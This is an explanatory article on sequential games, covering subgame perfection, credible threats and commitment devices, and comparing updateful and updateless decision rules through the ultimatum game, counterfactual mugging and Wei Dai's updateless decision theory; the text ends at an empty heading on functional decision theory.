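# Updateless and updateful agents in sequential games: subgame optimality and the need for commitment devices

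## Games played in turns and two ways of choosing in them

In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, a sequential game is a situation in which several parties act in turn and each party's result depends on what all of them do. Examples include haggling over the price of a car and competition between an established shop and a new one on the same street.

An agent in a sequential game can choose in two ways. An updateful agent waits for its turn and picks the action that looks best given everything it has learned by then. An updateless agent carries out the complete plan that looked best before it had learned anything, even at points where some other action would now give it a better outcome. In most everyday decisions, both choose the same actions. They can differ when other people adjust their behaviour to what they expect the agent to do, above all when the agent makes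 threats or promises. Carrying out a threat usually harms the agent too, and once the threat has failed, an updateful agent may have nothing to gain from carrying it out, so anyone who understands this can ignore the threat from the start.

### Trees, strategies and subgames

Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each step until it reaches an end point, where each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how much the player likes that outcome. Each point where a player must act is called a node. Chance can also decide moves, such as a coin flip or a card deal, and players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In some games every player sees all earlier moves, while in others, such as poker, a player cannot tell exactly which node the game has reached.

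An action is one move at one node. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out. In an example from Osborne (2005), *Strategic and extensive games*, one player can end the game at once by choosing X, or can choose W and perhaps get a further choice between Y and Z. "X, and Y if it came to that" and "X, and Z if it came to that" are different strategies, though nobody watching the game could tell which one the player had.

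The unused part of a plan matters because other choices depend on it. *Game Theory* (Slantchev, 2008) illustrates this with a small escalation game. A challenger can leave things as they are, for a payoff of 0 to both sides, or escalate. If it escalates, the defender can give way (10 for the challenger, −10 for the defender) or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger must either fight, at −15 for both, or back down, at −10 for itself and 10 for the defender. The challenger would back down, since −10 is better than −15, so the defender would resist. The challenger therefore does best to leave things as they are, but only because it would back down at a node it never reaches.

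A subgame is a part of a game that starts at one node, includes everything that can follow, and makes sense as a game by itself. If every player sees every move, each node starts a subgame. If some moves are hidden, a subgame must include all or none of the nodes that a player cannot tell apart, because otherwise the player would know more in the subgame than in the original game. By convention, the whole game is a subgame of itself.

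### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest, so nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*), though in some games the players have to randomise.

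In a sequential game, some of these equilibria look wrong. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* gives an example. A café near a university has all the student trade, and a coffee van is considering parking nearby. If the van comes, the café can fight it by cutting prices or accommodate it by keeping prices the same.

| | Van enters | Van stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Café's plan: accommodate | café 2, van 2 | café 5, van 1 |
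| Café's plan: fight | café 0, van 0 | café 5, van 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomised plans. In one, the van enters and the café accommodates it. In the other, the van stays away because the café would fight. The plan to fight can be part of an equilibrium because the café earns 5 with or without it as long as the van stays away. If the van did enter, the café would earn 0 by fighting and 2 by accommodating, so the threat to fight is not credible, and a van owner who sees this will enter.

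Osborne, discussing a game much like this one, gives two reasons to think the van owner would foresee the café's response. First, if newcomers sometimes enter by mistake, and established firms do what is best for them each time, newcomers will learn from experience what to expect. Second, the van owner knows the café's payoffs and can work out its response from them.

The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965 to rule out such equilibria. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a list of strategies that are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the café game, only "enter, accommodate" qualifies. Selten (1974) explained in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that the purpose had been to exclude "disequilibrium behavior" on "unreached subgames". He had at first called his equilibria "perfect",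 but by 1974 he had found that the definition still allowed some difficulties of the same sort, so he kept that name for a stricter concept and renamed the old one "subgame perfect". Selten shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash and John Harsanyi. In *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler said that Selten had excluded "empty threats and promises", the ones a player would have no interest in carrying out when the time came.

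Some critics object to the requirement, and Osborne himself finds it strained in some games. A node may be reachable only if a player has already acted against its own interest, yet the other players must still expect that player to act sensibly from then on.

### Optimality as a property of one strategy

Subgame perfection is a property of a whole list of strategies, one for each player. Comparing two kinds of agent requires a property that a single player's strategy can have or lack, such as subgame optimality. A strategy is subgame-optimal if the part of it that applies in each subgame is optimal within that subgame. This means that wherever the player has to move, the strategy's action maximises the player's expected payoff as calculated at that node, rather than from what the player believed before the game began. Slantchev uses the established term "sequentially rational" for much the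 same requirement.

"Optimal" here means optimal against what the other players will do, so whether a strategy is subgame-optimal usually depends on what those players are expected to do. Suppose the van owner assigns probability f to a price war. Entering is then worth 2 × (1 − f) and staying away is worth 1, so entering is better if f is below one half. The café needs no such estimate because it moves last. Once the van has entered, the café gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, whatever the van owner expected. If every player's strategy is subgame-optimal against the others' actual strategies, the strategies together form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

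A strategy that fails the test is called subgame-suboptimal, but it can still earn more than a subgame-optimal one. If the van owner believed the café's plan to fight, the café would earn 5, whereas it earns 2 with the subgame-optimal plan. The difficulty is convincing the van owner that the café would actually fight.

### Updateful and updateless agents

The exact definitions of the two agents use two kinds of expected payoff. The ex ante value of a strategy is the expected payoff of the whole plan before the game starts, calculated from the agent's prior (the probabilities it assigns before receiving any information). The node value of an action is its expected payoff at a node, given everything the agent has learned on the way there.

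At each node, an updateful agent picks the action with the highest node value, while an updateless agent picks the action that belongs to the strategy with the highest ex ante value.

The vocabulary comes from updateless decision theory, which was developed on the web forum LessWrong and which LessWrong credits to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. Its proponents usually call a strategy a "policy". According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, they aim partly to remove the condition of subgame perfection. In its example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat takes effort and gains Alice nothing. But if Bob is unlikely to steal from people who carry out such threats, Alice will seldom have to act on hers, and being that sort of person benefits her overall. The full theory also changes how an agent works out the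 consequences of an action, but the definition above adopts only the choice of a whole strategy by its value under the prior.

### The ultimatum game

Two players have $10 to divide, and they meet only once. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of dollars, from $1 to $9. The responder sees the offer and either accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If it refuses, both get nothing.

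In *Ultimatum Game*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to the sale of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value for them to share. A buyer who seems unwilling to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that value, equivalent to offering $1 out of $10. The seller can accept or refuse, in which case neither gains anything. Real haggling allows counteroffers and reputations, which the ultimatum game leaves out.

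The proposer has one node and nine strategies. The responder has nine nodes, one for each possible offer, and its strategy must give an answer at every node, so it has 2⁹ = 512 strategies. "Accept anything" is one strategy and "refuse anything below $5" is another. Endriss (2024), in *Game Theory 2024*, draws a smaller version in which the proposer can offer only $5, $3 or $1 and the responder has eight strategies. Even in this version, Nash equilibrium does not determine how the money is divided. In one equilibrium the players split the money evenly because the responder would refuse both smaller offers. Endriss objects that these refusals are not credible, meaning the proposer has no reason to expect them.

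Two further assumptions make the game a test of the two agents. The proposer knows the responder's strategy before making its offer and can play only subgame-optimal strategies.

### The claim and its assumptions

The claim is that an updateless responder can hold out for $9, while an updateful responder cannot unless it has a commitment device or cares about something besides money. A commitment device is anything outside the agent's choice rule that removes a later option, changes its payoff or hands the choice to someone else. According to Yudkowsky, the updateless responder gets $9, while a responder that follows either causal or evidential decision theory, the two leading conventional accounts of rational choice, gets $1. Both responders face the same tree, payoffs and offer, and differ only in how they choose.

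Several assumptions stand behind these figures.

- The players meet once, and no reputation hangs on the result. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* attaches this condition to the standard answer in economics, which is that the proposer should offer $1 and the responder should take it. If later partners could hear of a refusal, refusing might pay for itself, and an updateful responder could turn down small offers too.

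- Both players care only about their own dollars. People in laboratories plainly do not behave that way: in one set of figures that Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 45% of $3 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. For somebody to whom spurning a mean offer is worth more than a dollar, refusing $1 is subgame-optimal, and no special choice rule is needed to explain it. A simple dislike of unequal results does not fit the evidence well, though, since people accept $2 far more often when they know that the rules kept the proposer from offering more.

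- The amounts come in whole dollars, with at least one dollar for each side. If the players could divide the money to the cent, $9.99 would take the place of $9.

- The proposer knows the responder's actual strategy. Game theorists often assume that the players know the structure of the game and know each other to be rational, but that would not be enough here, because the dispute is over what a rational responder does. Yudkowsky supposes instead that the players understand each other's decision procedures and can predict each other by simulation, proof or abstract reasoning. Arbital asks what a proposer should offer after it has simulated a responder and seen it refuse everything below $9.

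- The proposer cannot hold out in its turn. Because it plays only subgame-optimal strategies, it treats the responder's strategy as a fact and makes whatever offer pays best against it. A proposer that could settle in advance on never offering more than $1, and let the responder know it, would put the responder in the position that the claim reserves for the proposer.

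## What an updateful agent does at each node

An updateful agent deals with each node in four steps.

1. It takes in whatever it has learned on the way, including the other players' moves.
2. It conditions its prior on this information. That is, it drops every possibility that the information rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1.
3. It works out the node value of each available action.
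4. It takes the action with the highest node value.

If h stands for everything the agent has learned, the node value of an action a is

V(a | h) = Σ P(o | h, a) × u(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | h, a) is the probability of outcome o given the information h and the action a, and u(o) is the agent's payoff in that outcome.

Suppose the van owner is thinking of parking near the café, and some café owners enjoy a price war and would fight one. The van owner puts the chance of facing such an owner at 30%. Entering is then worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, against 1 for staying away, so the van owner would enter. But then the café owner puts up a sign promising to undercut any rival. Suppose 90% of the owners who would fight put up such a sign, and 30% of the others do. The probability of a sign and a fighter is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of a sign and a peaceful owner is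 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After seeing the sign, the van owner rules out the cases without one and raises the chance of a fight to 0.27 / 0.48, or about 56%. Entering is now worth only 0.875, so the van owner stays away.

If the agent will move again later, the value of an action also depends on what the agent will do then. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, deal with this by recursion:

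V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here e is the agent's next observation, u(e) is the payoff that comes with it, and the last term is the value of the new position, calculated with the action the agent will actually take there.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about how the action should enter these formulas. In evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own action as a piece of evidence and asks what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. In causal decision theory, it counts only what the action would bring about. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two values of an action d like this:

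- Evidential: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- Causal: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

E[U] is the expected payoff, and "do" marks an action that is set from outside, so it carries no information about its causes. Both lines include the agent's observations, Obs = obs, which means that an agent of either kind conditions on its observations before comparing actions. Both theories are therefore updateful in their usual form.

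A variant of Newcomb's problem, the standard case on which the two theories disagree, shows this. In the original problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because it values that choice at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

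In the variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would leave the $1,000 behind. Now the causal and evidential agents each take both boxes. The evidential agent can already see what is in the second box, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. MacDermott and colleagues add that a causal agent that did not condition on its observations would take one box here, which means that whether an agent updates is separate from whether it reasons causally or evidentially.

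The responder in the ultimatum game is in much the same position as the agent in front of the transparent boxes, because it can see the offer. Accepting $1 neither causes a different offer nor gives any evidence of one, so causal and evidential responders both compare $1 with nothing.

### Backward induction in the ultimatum game

Game theorists use backward induction to work out how updateful players will behave. They start at the last nodes of the tree, where every action ends the game, and find the best action for whoever moves there. They replace each of these nodes with the payoffs from its best action, which produces a shorter tree, and repeat until they reach the root. Ernst Zermelo reasoned this way about chess in 1913. The method works in every finite game in which the players see all earlier moves, and it gives a single answer if no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes.

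In the ultimatum game, the last nodes are the nine at which the responder accepts or refuses an offer. At the node where the offer is $x, accepting is worth x and refusing is worth 0. Since x is at least 1, the responder accepts at all nine nodes, which rules out all of its 512 strategies except "accept anything". The proposer can now replace each of these nodes with a payoff of 10 − x for itself. That payoff is largest when x is 1, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9, and the responder accepts.

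The lowest offer in this version is $1 because an offer of $0 would create a tie. A responder offered $0 gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, so both actions have the highest node value, and the rule for updateful agents does not determine which it chooses. The proposer offers $0 if the responder would accept it and $1 if the responder would refuse. If the responder would accept $0 with probability p, offering $0 is worth 10p to the proposer and offering $1 is worth 9, so the proposer offers $0 when p is above 0.9.

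Ties cause more trouble if the players can divide the money as finely as they like. Against a responder that refuses $0 but accepts everything above it, the proposer has no best offer, because it can always do better by offering a smaller positive amount. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore the one in which the responder accepts even $0. In all of these versions, the tie is worth at most one unit of money to the responder, so an updateful responder cannot use it to get anywhere near $9.

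### Why an announcement changes nothing

Suppose the responder can speak before the proposer makes its offer, and says it will refuse anything less than $9. This adds a node at the start of the tree but leaves the offers, the nine responder nodes and the payoffs unchanged. If the offer is $1, the responder still gets $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it accepts. The proposer foresees this and offers $1 whatever the responder has said.

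The sign in the café window affected the van owner only because the van owner was unsure of the café owner's payoffs and the sign was evidence about them. The proposer in the ultimatum game already knows the responder's payoffs and how it chooses, so it learns nothing from an announcement. If the sign cost nothing to put up, it would soon lose its effect, since peaceful café owners would want one too.

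The responder could try to back up its threat by vowing to throw away all its money if it ever accepts a cent. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* finds that this vow fails in the same way as the original threat. Once the responder has accepted the cent, it has no incentive to throw anything away. The vow only adds another node at which the responder will do whatever is best for it at that point, so something outside the responder would have to enforce the vow.

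Promises can lack credibility for the same reason as threats. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) discusses an example that goes back to David Hume. Two farmers could help each other with the harvest, and one farmer's field ripens first. The first farmer would like to promise help later in return for help now. But once the first field is harvested, returning the favour would take work and bring that farmer no benefit, so the neighbour does not believe the promise and does not help. Each farmer harvests alone, though both would have preferred to work together. The lack of credibility harms both farmers, whereas in the ultimatum game it only moves money from the responder to the proposer.

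### Checking a strategy one node at a time

Backward induction finds subgame-optimal strategies. The one-shot deviation principle provides a way to check whether a given strategy is subgame-optimal without comparing it with every other strategy in every subgame. In a finite game with visible moves, and with the other players' strategies held fixed, a strategy is optimal in every subgame if and only if the player cannot gain by changing its action at any single node and following the original strategy everywhere else. The gain is measured from the node where the change occurs.

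The proof works backwards from the last change. Suppose that no single change raises the player's payoff, but some combination of changes does. From the last node where the combination departs from the original strategy, the two strategies differ in only one action, and by assumption that change does not raise the payoff. The player can therefore undo it without losing anything. The same argument then applies to the next-to-last change, and so on. After finitely many steps the player is back at the original strategy and has lost nothing, so the combination cannot have been an improvement. The principle also holds in games without a last move, provided that payoffs in the distant future count for little enough.

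In the escalation game, the challenger's strategy was to leave things as they are and to back down if resisted, and the defender would resist. If the challenger changed only its first action, it would get −10 instead of 0. If it changed only its second, it would get −15 instead of −10 from that node on. Neither change raises its payoff, so the principle guarantees that making both changes doesn't either, and escalating and then fighting does give −15. By contrast, a responder with the strategy "refuse anything below $9" could do better at eight of its nine nodes, where switching to "accept" would bring in between $1 and $8.

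An updateful agent in effect performs this check whenever it moves. It takes its own later choices as given and picks the best available action. No single change could then improve on what it does, so its strategy is subgame-optimal. *Optimality, Equilibrium, and Curb Sets in Decision Problems Without Commitment* describes the same restriction by treating one decision maker as many selves, one for each history, all with the same payoffs. The subgame-optimal strategies are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria among these selves.

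The restriction comes from how the agent chooses. The rules of the ultimatum game allow the responder to refuse $1, and 511 of its 512 strategies contain at least one refusal. An updateful responder may also understand that it would earn more if it were going to refuse low offers. That knowledge does not help, because when the $1 offer arrives, the responder will still compare $1 with nothing.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

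Updateful agents can still plan, well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the difference with the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home, but who will want to stay on their island once he has heard them. A naive planner assumes that every path through the tree is open to it. Naive Ulysses sails up to the island unbound, intending to carry on home, and never leaves. A sophisticated planner first predicts what it will choose at later nodes and plans only what it will carry out. Sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast and gets home with some humiliation. He likes this outcome less than sailing past freely but much more than staying.

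A naive planner can postpone a reward forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a reward now or wait for a slightly larger one, and cares only about the present step and the next. At the first step, it decides to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it prefers to wait again. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything.

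*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* points out that an agent is automatically sophisticated if it maximises at every moment and correctly predicts its own later choices. The recursive formula describes this agent. The *Decision Theory* entry treats sophisticated planning as the rational kind, though some philosophers defend a "resolute" planner that sticks to its original plan.

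In the cases of Ulysses and the postponed reward, the agent's preferences change over time. The two farmers and the players in the escalation game keep the same preferences throughout. A naive challenger in that game would escalate, planning to fight if the defender resisted but expecting it to give way. The defender can see that the challenger will back down, so it resists. The challenger then backs down and gets −10, whereas a sophisticated challenger would not have escalated and would have got 0.

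In the ultimatum game, a sophisticated responder earns no more than a naive one. The naive responder compares its 512 strategies, finds that "refuse anything below $9" would be worth the most, and adopts it. The proposer knows what the responder will actually do and offers $1, and the responder abandons its plan and accepts. The sophisticated responder foresees that it will accept any offer, plans to do so, and also gets $1. It follows its plan but earns $8 less than a credible refusal would have earned.

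### Two meanings of "dynamic inconsistency"

Writers on the subject disagree about whether such a responder is "dynamically inconsistent", because they use the term for two different things.

In one sense, an agent is inconsistent if it adopts a plan and later departs from it. Everitt and colleagues use "time inconsistency" in this way and attribute it to bad planning, because the agent has wrongly predicted its own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, when the time comes, always prefers one more small indulgence. Sophisticated planners are consistent in this sense because they never adopt a plan they will abandon.

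In the other sense, an agent is inconsistent if it would gain by binding itself. Economists use a similar idea when they call a plan dynamically inconsistent if it is best in advance but will not be optimal when the time comes to act on it. A common example is a government's policy of never negotiating over hostages. The policy may deter kidnappers, but in each kidnapping the government has a reason to make an exception, and foreseeing this does not remove the problem.

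The two senses conflicted in a LessWrong discussion. Martín Soto had described a bet in which someone tosses a coin. On one result, they ask the agent for $100. On the other, they pay the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid the $100. Before the toss, an agent that pays has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. Causal and evidential agents would therefore like to commit to paying, but if they have not done so when asked for the $100, they refuse. Soto called this "dynamic instability" because versions of the agent at different times seem to work against each other.

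A commenter, Sylvester, objected that a sophisticated planner would refuse to pay but still be dynamically consistent in the standard sense, since it never planned to pay. Wei Dai suggested a separate test, which is whether an agent that could rewrite its own decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated planner seems to fail this test, because before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays. Soto then explained that by stability he meant not needing commitments. A decision theory is stable in this sense if an agent that follows it always acts as it would if it could also bind itself to a plan.

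The sophisticated responder in the ultimatum game is consistent because it does what it planned to do, but unstable because it would pay any price below $8 for a device that forced it to refuse low offers. A naive responder has the same need for the device but would not buy one, because it expects to keep to its plan unaided. Sylvester thought Soto's definition was slightly question-begging and asked whether instability is a fault. A sophisticated responder has made no error about its payoffs, the proposer or its own future choices, so any fault would have to lie in its decision rule.

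## What an updateless agent does at each node

An updateless agent compares whole strategies before it looks at where it is in the game. It chooses its move in four steps.

1. It lists the strategies open to it, each with an action for every situation it might face.
2. It works out the ex ante value of each strategy from its prior.
3. It picks the strategy with the highest ex ante value.
4. It finds out which situation it is in and takes the action that this strategy lists for that situation.

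The ex ante value of a strategy s is

V(s) = Σ P(o | s) × u(o)

Here P(o | s) is the prior probability of outcome o if the agent follows strategy s, and u(o) is the agent's payoff in that outcome. Unlike the formula for node values, this one has no term h for everything the agent has learned, because the agent uses that information only in the fourth step.

The agent can do all of this when its turn comes, as long as it calculates from the prior. It gets the same ranking whenever it calculates, so it does not need to plan in advance or have the willpower to stick to a plan.

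### Learning without re-ranking

An updateless agent does respond to evidence, although its name can suggest otherwise. The van owner who looks for a sign in the café window is an example. The probabilities are the same as before, and the owner has four strategies.

| Van owner's strategy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Enter, sign or no sign | 1.40 |
| Enter only if there is no sign | 1.46 |
| Enter only if there is a sign | 0.94 |
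| Never enter | 1.00 |

For the best of these, the calculation is 0.49 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 1.46, where 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) is the chance of finding a peaceful owner and no sign, and 0.48 is the chance of finding a sign. An updateless van owner therefore stays away on seeing a sign, as the updateful one did, but without working out that the chance of a fight has risen to 56%.

Wei Dai gives a longer example in the post that introduced the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. It earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. A strategy here is a function from the colours drawn so far to a probability. The strategy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are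 red. An agent that follows it states 1/2 at first, then 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after a second. An agent that updated its beliefs after every draw would give the same numbers.

An updateless agent uses new information to find which action its strategy prescribes, but never to re-rank its strategies. Re-ranking would have led to the same actions in the café and urn examples, but not in the ultimatum game.

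### The ultimatum game

The responder has 512 strategies, and the proposer knows which one it is facing. The proposer keeps $10 minus its offer, so it makes the lowest offer that the responder's strategy accepts. The strategy's ex ante value to the responder is therefore the amount of that offer.

Of the 512 strategies, 256 accept $1 and are worth $1. Another 128 refuse $1 but accept $2, and are worth $2. The number halves with each additional dollar until only one strategy is worth $9: the one that refuses every offer below $9 and accepts $9. The one remaining strategy refuses every offer and is worth nothing.

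The updateless responder picks the strategy worth $9. The proposer can see that it would get $1 by offering $9 and nothing by offering less, so it offers $9, and the responder accepts. A responder whose strategy was to accept any offer would have received $1 from the same proposer.

The responder never has to carry out any of the strategy's eight refusals, but each one is necessary. If the responder switched to accepting an offer of $1, the proposer would offer $1 and the responder would get $8 less. If it switched to accepting $8 instead, it would get $1 less. At the nodes where the responder receives those offers, the same changes look like gains of $1 and $8.

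If the proposer offered $1 after all, the responder would refuse, and both would get nothing. The responder would know that it could gain a dollar by accepting and could no longer gain anything by refusing. It would also know that something had gone wrong, since a proposer that knew its strategy and wanted money would not have made this offer. But the responder ranks strategies by their ex ante values, so this knowledge doesn't change the ranking. If it had thought mistaken offers likely enough, it would have counted them in those values and might have chosen a different strategy.

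### Counterfactual mugging

In the ultimatum game, play should never reach the branches that contain the refusals, but in counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent has a fifty-fifty chance of having to pay. Vladimir Nesov posed this problem on LessWrong in March 2009, and Soto's bet, described above, is a version with a smaller prize.

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a completely honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. They will never meet again, and nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

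The agent has two strategies, since it makes a choice only if the coin lands tails.

- Paying when asked has an ex ante value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- Refusing has an ex ante value of $0, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin.

At the node where Omega asks for the money, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so an updateful agent refuses. An updateless agent pays. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains that the agent's decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, that the two have equal weight, and that learning the coin landed tails does not change the weights.

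Nesov designed the case so that the agent learns of the game only after the coin toss and could not have prepared for it. With advance notice, an updateful agent would gladly have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if it ever refused to pay Omega. The $4,950 is therefore the expected value of paying as calculated from the prior, and the agent may never have evaluated the game from that position.

In the discussion of Nesov's post, one reader invented a second being, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so an updateless agent pays only if p is below about 0.33. This is true even after it meets Omega, because it still gives No-mega its prior weight, whereas an updateful agent would drop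 No-mega from its calculations. An updateless agent's choice can therefore depend heavily on its prior, including the probabilities it gave to situations it now knows it is not in.

In a symmetric version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Yet at either node, paying lowers the agent's payoff by $100, because the prize depends only on what it would have done at the other node.

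### The Newcomb problem with transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is again right 99% of the time. It puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million.

An updateless agent compares four strategies, because it can find the second box full or empty and has two possible choices in each case.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Ex ante value |
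|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the second box | Take only the second box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second box | $10,010 |

The best strategy gets the million 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the agent finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. An agent that always takes both boxes, as causal and evidential agents do, usually finds the second box empty and gets $1,001,000 only when the predictor makes a mistake.

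An updateless agent that sees the million therefore gives up $1,000 that it could take without losing the million. Following the best strategy in this game costs the agent that $1,000 almost every time it plays.

Under some rules for filling the second box, no predictor could be accurate about certain agents. Suppose the predictor filled it whenever it expected the agent to take one box, whatever the agent saw. An agent that planned to take one box only if the second was empty would then prove every prediction wrong. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, avoids this by barring such agents from the game. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast the agent's response to one particular observation, a full box. More generally, they propose that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning how it would respond to each possible observation,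 and not on its final decision.

### Dai's rule of 2009

Dai started by considering a computer program that has to choose its own output. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or a list of possible programs, and some of these call the agent's program as they run. The agent has preferences about how the world programs run.

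The agent then asks what would follow if it returned Y on input X. Every part of the world that runs the agent's program on X would receive Y. So would any part that runs a different program which always gives the same answers, such as a predictor's model of the agent. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the world programs would run for each possible output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule in this form:

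EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a complete history of how all the world programs run, and U(E) is its payoff to the agent. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent returns Y on input X. The agent returns the Y that maximizes the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all histories E.

The agent uses the input X in the formula only to identify which question it is answering, not as evidence about which history is real. The sum still includes histories in which the agent never receives X, and these can affect the choice if a predictor in them has worked out what the agent would do on receiving it. If a world program does not depend on the output Y, its history is equally likely whatever the agent chooses, so it does not affect the comparison and the agent does not need to rule it out.

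Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands on the side where Omega asks for money, the agent ends up with $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses. If the coin lands on the other side, the agent ends up with $10,100 if Omega predicts that it would pay, and $100 otherwise. If Omega predicts correctly, paying gives an average of $5,050 and refusing gives $100. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov calculated.

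Dai left two large problems open. One was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, including what its own program returns. The other was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The post did not use the name "updateless decision theory", which came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

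### The repair of 2010

Under the 2009 rule, an agent chooses one output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that choosing each output separately would produce the best overall strategy, but found in 2010 that it might not.

In the case that prompted the change, Omega makes two copies of an agent and numbers them 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

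Under the 2009 rule, copy 1's better answer to the input "1" depends on what copy 2 will do. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, the two answers are tied. Copy 2 faces the same tie. Since both run the same program, they may well break the tie the same way, say by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet, and then both get nothing. Suitable beliefs about the other copy's choice would solve the problem, but the rule does not supply them.

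The repaired version, which Dai called UDT1.1, chooses among complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Here there are four: "A on 1, A on 2", "A on 1, B on 2", "B on 1, A on 2" and "B on 1, B on 2". The two mappings with different letters earn $20 in total, and the others earn nothing. The best mappings are still tied, but this tie is harmless. Whatever method the program uses to break it, both copies arrive at the same mapping and each follows its own line. In McAllister's notation, the value of a mapping f is

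EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping f* without looking at its input. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected payoff again.

The 2009 rule can also fail when there is no tie. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees the result of a coin flip and then asks for either $10 or $20. It gets what it asks for only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Asking for $20 on both sides is best. But suppose an agent following the 2009 rule thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would ask for $20 on the other side. Asking for $20 is then worth 0.2 × $20 = $4, and asking for $10 is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, so it asks for $10. It would reason the same way if the coin had landed the other way. An agent following the repaired rule compares the mappings directly, so it always asks for $20.

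The difference also matters in the ultimatum game, for example when a responder follows the 2009 rule, expects to accept an offer of exactly $5 and refuse all others, and breaks ties by refusing.

- If the offer is below $5, accepting would mean that the proposer could get away with that lower offer, so the responder refuses.
- If the offer is $5, refusing would leave no offer that the responder accepts, so it accepts.
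- If the offer is above $5, its answer makes no difference, because the proposer would offer $5 either way. The responder refuses.

Each answer is best given the others, and the responder gets $5. To get $9, it would have to change two answers together, refusing $5 and accepting $9. The one-shot deviation principle does not hold for ex ante values, because the proposer's offer depends on all nine answers. The updateless agent defined above corresponds to the 2010 version.

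### Functional decision theory

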